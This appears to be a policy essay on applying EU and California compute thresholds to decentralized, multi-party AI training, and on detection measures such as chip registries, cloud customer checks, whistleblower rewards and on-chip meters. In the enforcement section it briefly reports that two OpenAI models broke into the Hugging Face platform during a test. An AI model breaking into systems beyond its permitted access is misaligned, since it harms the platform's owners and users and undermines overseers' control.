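Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed relying on outside assessments, with protection against political favoritism. Rozenshtein also concludes that Congress should write the rules. Legislation is a better answer to the June order than a network beyond anyone's control, which would defeat a well-founded order as easily as an arbitrary one. Legislation offers less to users in other countries, because Congress has little reason to protect their access. Their best protection is an open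 model some months behind the frontier, which Chinese companies already provide without selling tokens.

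## Detecting scattered training and deciding who answers for it

The Commerce Department could stop Claude Fable 5 with one letter because Anthropic held every copy of the model. If seventy strangers trained a model together, as Covenant-72B's contributors did, but used enough computation to cross a legal threshold, a regulator would have to decide whether the law still applied and who had to comply. The regulator would also have to find out about the training run, and scattering the work mainly makes the run harder to detect.

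### What counts toward a threshold

The EU and California both count a model's total compute, wherever the computers are. If a developer creates a model by averaging or merging weights, as scattered runs do, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute spent on all of those weights. Covenant-72B's contributors each trained a copy of the model, and the software averaged their changes, so the compute behind every accepted update would count.

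It is less clear whether updates that the network rejects count toward the total. Covenant AI's validator rejected about three in ten. The Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributed to a model's abilities, including computation used to make synthetic data that they later discard, but not experiments that only informed the researchers. A rejected update never changed the model, so it probably doesn't count. If rejected updates did count, the total for a run like Covenant-72B would rise by about 44 percent.

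An organizer would struggle to argue that it couldn't know the total. Providers should estimate their training compute to within 30 percent before the main run starts. They may calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training text instead of counting chips, and an organizer knows both figures even if it doesn't know who will join. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the organizer has two weeks to notify the Commission, possibly months before the model exists.

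Contests like Teutonic, in which strangers take turns improving one model, fit the rules less well. The Commission generally treats someone who modifies another developer's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Each contestant in a long series could stay below a third while the total passed 10^25 FLOP. However, work done on a provider's behalf remains part of the same model, so the Commission could hold the contest's organizer responsible for the whole series. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

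### The provider of a jointly trained model

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. When a group trains a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it may treat the group as the provider instead. Covenant AI chose the data and the design and released the weights, so it would be the provider of Covenant-72B. The individual contributors would have no obligations under these rules, and neither would a website that only hosts the download.

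A network with no coordinator would be a harder case. The Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might cover an association without legal form, similar to what a California court found the token holders of Ooki DAO to be. The Commission could fine such a body up to €15 million even if it had no turnover, but it would need to find someone to collect the money from. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving them away. Unpaid volunteers might therefore fall outside the Act, but a network that pays its contributors in a tradable token would have a much weaker argument for exemption.

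Open-weight models get a partial exemption. Their providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and other businesses, and a foreign provider doesn't need a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The license must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the provider may not charge for access, directly or through advertising. The Commission's examples do not mention tokens. A network that required users to spend its token to reach the model would probably lose the exemption, while one that paid contributors in tokens and let everyone download the result would probably keep it. The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic risk.

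| Model trained by strangers | Main EU duties, if it is on the EU market | Main duties under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10^23 FLOP), open weights | Copyright policy and summary of training data | None |
| The same model, available only as a paid service | Also technical documentation and, for a foreign provider, an EU representative | None |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, open weights | All of the above, plus notification, risk assessment, incident reports and security | None |
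| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, open weights, little revenue | The same | Transparency report and incident reports, with no civil penalty |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. A contributor who supplies a seventieth of the computing power for a run near that threshold falls far short of it. The organizer started the run and planned its full size, so it would fit the definition if a court accepted that it "used" other people's computers. Sharing copies with contributors during the run would not count as deployment, because the law excludes giving a model to third parties mainly to develop it. The law's transparency report would therefore be due when the organizer published the weights.

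SB 53's civil penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A token-funded organizer with little revenue could break the law by publishing no report and owe no fine under it. The legislature foresaw part of this problem, declaring in the bill that models from smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that California may need further legislation when they do.

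### The EU's reach over its market

The AI Act applies to foreign providers that offer a model in Europe, and also covers models that enter Europe inside other products. Suppose a network offers its model only in Asia, and a German company builds it into software for European hospitals. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market, with the network as its provider. If the network had clearly excluded European use, the German company would become the provider instead. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, that company would have to assess and reduce the risks of a model it did not train and may know little about. Most companies would choose another model. As with port inspection, a regulator that can't reach a foreign owner can still reach the businesses that deal with it. These rules don't affect someone in Europe who downloads the weights for private use.

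The EU is now testing how far its powers go against ordinary companies. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

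The AI Office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office first heard about incidents at OpenAI from the company itself, it is unlikely to discover an unannounced training run without outside help.

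### The dispute over detection

Compute rules depend heavily on honest reporting. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

In autumn 2024, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that these thresholds would not last. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers startups as well as large companies, so regulators have to raise it. But developers also learn to build capable models with less computation, and a higher threshold misses those models. Ball noted that models with 8 billion parameters could match the original GPT-4 on important tests only 18 months after its release.

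Ball thought decentralized training would make this worse because a developer could divide a run among data centers and hide its full size. Rules that require data centers to identify large customers would also use a compute threshold, and the work at each site might fall below it. Ball worried mainly about less visible actors rather than OpenAI or its main rivals, which have no obvious wish to hide. Ball thought training at thousands of separate sites was conceivable, but a network of millions of personal devices was unlikely. The essay compares strict control of AI to the war on drugs, which it presents as a policy that drives an activity out of sight.

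Two years later, the point about efficiency has held up better than the point about scattering. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below California's threshold even though a single company trained them, while the largest training run by strangers was far below it. Washington has not imposed the general duty to identify cloud customers that Ball expected, but its November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies counts linked data centers together, which would make a training run divided among them easier to detect.

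Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the opposite view. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the magazine that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even if they spread the training over many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to spot a customer who split a training run among them. According to the article, hidden sites would probably also need huge fiber-optic connections, whose construction would attract attention.

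Parts of this reply are out of date. Covenant-72B's contributors needed no special cables, because they compressed their updates and exchanged them only occasionally. Cloud companies have no general program for sharing customer data. Heim and Pilz also assumed that future models would need about ten times as much compute and so be easier to track, but Anthropic's figures show that a developer can stay at or near the frontier with less compute than many outsiders expected. Their main caveat was that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips, and reinforcement learning has since become a major source of improvement. Still, nobody outside the large companies is known to have assembled enough chips for a frontier run, so Heim and Pilz appear to be right about the frontier today, though their argument is weaker for models some distance behind it.

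Kryś and colleagues worry that a decentralized model could be hard to stop as well as hard to find. Governments can still approach the data centers that run an open model for many users, but if a peer-to-peer network trained and ran the model with no central server, officials might find no obvious place to intervene. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad, and they also see benefits, such as less concentrated power and the chance to train on private data that never leaves its owner. They think governments may not need to act if such models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve.

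By one count, the main startups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and Prime Intellect hoped to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, the largest known training run by strangers, fell well short of o3. Its small team could have ended the run at any time, and a network that no one can shut down is still only planned.

In *Rethinking AI Governance* (July 2024), Milton Mueller objects to governing AI separately. Mueller argues that what people call AI is a collection of applications running on a worldwide system of connected computers, so governing it would mean governing the entire digital economy. On this view, proposals for governing AI are often unworkable or need an extraordinary centralization of power that could backfire on those who want it. *It's just distributed computing*, a later version of the paper, stresses that machine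 learning has raised much the same policy concerns since the rise of the internet.

Mueller's judgment that such controls are unworkable is too strong for the largest companies, which have submitted to the EU's notification rules and to American orders, but it is more persuasive for small networks. The June 2026 order against Anthropic has also strengthened the warning about concentrated power.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models distributed training and finds that a determined developer could cross existing thresholds on unregistered hardware, but that the cost would rise steeply with scale. Governments would therefore have the most trouble detecting models that are cheap to train, including any that cross the EU's threshold without being among the most capable.

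### Proposed remedies

Rahman also rates several countermeasures, relying on judgment rather than measurement and assuming that governments are actively looking for hidden training under strict rules. Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates such rules.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
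| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first three and rejects the last two. Limiting everyone's internet speed would punish millions of households to inconvenience a few developers.

A **chip registry** would record who owns each advanced chip and every later sale. Scattered training uses chips less efficiently than one data center does, so a hidden project would need more of them and would leave more gaps in the records. Governments could start with newly made chips, since only a few companies produce them. The millions already in use would be much harder to trace, and a registry in one country would not cover chips in others. A registry without later checks would probably have accepted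 the purchases of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, because they looked legitimate on paper. The effect on privacy would be modest if the registry covered only data-center chips, whose owners are mostly companies. Extending it to gaming cards would put the names of ordinary households in a government database.

**Identity checks by cloud providers** could begin sooner. Providers already record chip-hours, equipment and power use for billing, and Ansari judges that these records could be used now. Checking the identity of large customers and their owners would take some more work. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.

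Such checks need not affect many people. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, so a warning at a tenth of that would come after 800,000 hours, or about $2.4 million in rent. Few university labs or small companies would reach it. But no provider knows what a customer rents elsewhere, so providers would have to pool their records, which would reveal the industry's customers and plans to whoever held them. The checks also wouldn't cover people who own their chips, and small owners on token markets have neither the staff nor much reason to run the checks.

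Software can also guess what a customer is computing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Researchers tested the classifiers in a cooperative setting, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms, so a provider that relied on these tools might report scientists who weren't training AI.

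**Whistleblower rewards** are cheap and suit this problem well. A project with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their reports lead to. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create a similar program for violations of chip export controls. The EU has opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, along with a complaint form for the public.

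These programs would work poorly for a token network. SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing safety risks, and someone who lends a server in return for tokens is not an employee. A reward that depends on a penalty is worth little if the network has no assets to seize. A fixed payment from public funds would solve that problem, though it might attract more false accusations. The programs would otherwise intrude little on privacy, because officials would investigate after a report instead of watching everyone.

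**Inspections** on short notice have a precedent in arms control. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites under a treaty that took effect in 2011, but no comparable treaty exists for AI. Finding one training site could produce evidence about the others. The Commission's guidelines list information requests, model evaluations, corrective measures and fines as enforcement powers, but not searches of data centers. A national government could search a building under its ordinary criminal law if it suspected a crime, but most countries have not made unreported training a crime. Inspecting a commercial data center would expose its customers' secrets, and inspecting a server in someone's home would be much more intrusive and should require a court's approval.

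**On-chip mechanisms** would make the hardware count its own operations or stop working without a valid license. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but they exist to help engineers find faults and would be easy to tamper with. One proposed design would add 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, using less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Securing the blocks against an owner who can open the chip is much harder than finding space for them, and one review that Ansari cites found no working prototypes. The estimate in Ansari's paper is 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years before enough such chips are in use. If manufacturers began now, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

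A meter also doesn't record what the operations were for, so regulators would need other records to distinguish a language model from a weather forecast. A license that chips must renew would be more intrusive. Whoever issued it could switch off a hospital's or a foreign university's computers, the kind of central power Mueller warned about. After the June order against Anthropic, other countries would have good reason to refuse chips that Washington could disable.

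Lawmakers could instead place **duties on companies** based on their AI spending, however much compute each model takes. California does this in part, since its heaviest duties depend on revenue, but they apply only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. Dropping the compute condition would cover a developer that spends billions of dollars on many efficient models, without requiring anyone to monitor chips. It would not catch a small organization that trains one dangerous model cheaply, so regulators would still need some test of what models can do.

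A revenue test works badly for a token network, which may have no customers. A spending test would work better, because networks like Bittensor record token payments on a public ledger, where officials can see what a subnet pays its contributors. The ledger doesn't show the chips that contributors rent with dollars, and it identifies people only by account number. But it would show when a project had grown large enough for officials to start asking questions, and the subnet's owner would be the obvious person to ask. California's Department of Technology could propose such a test in its first recommendations, due on 1 January 2027.
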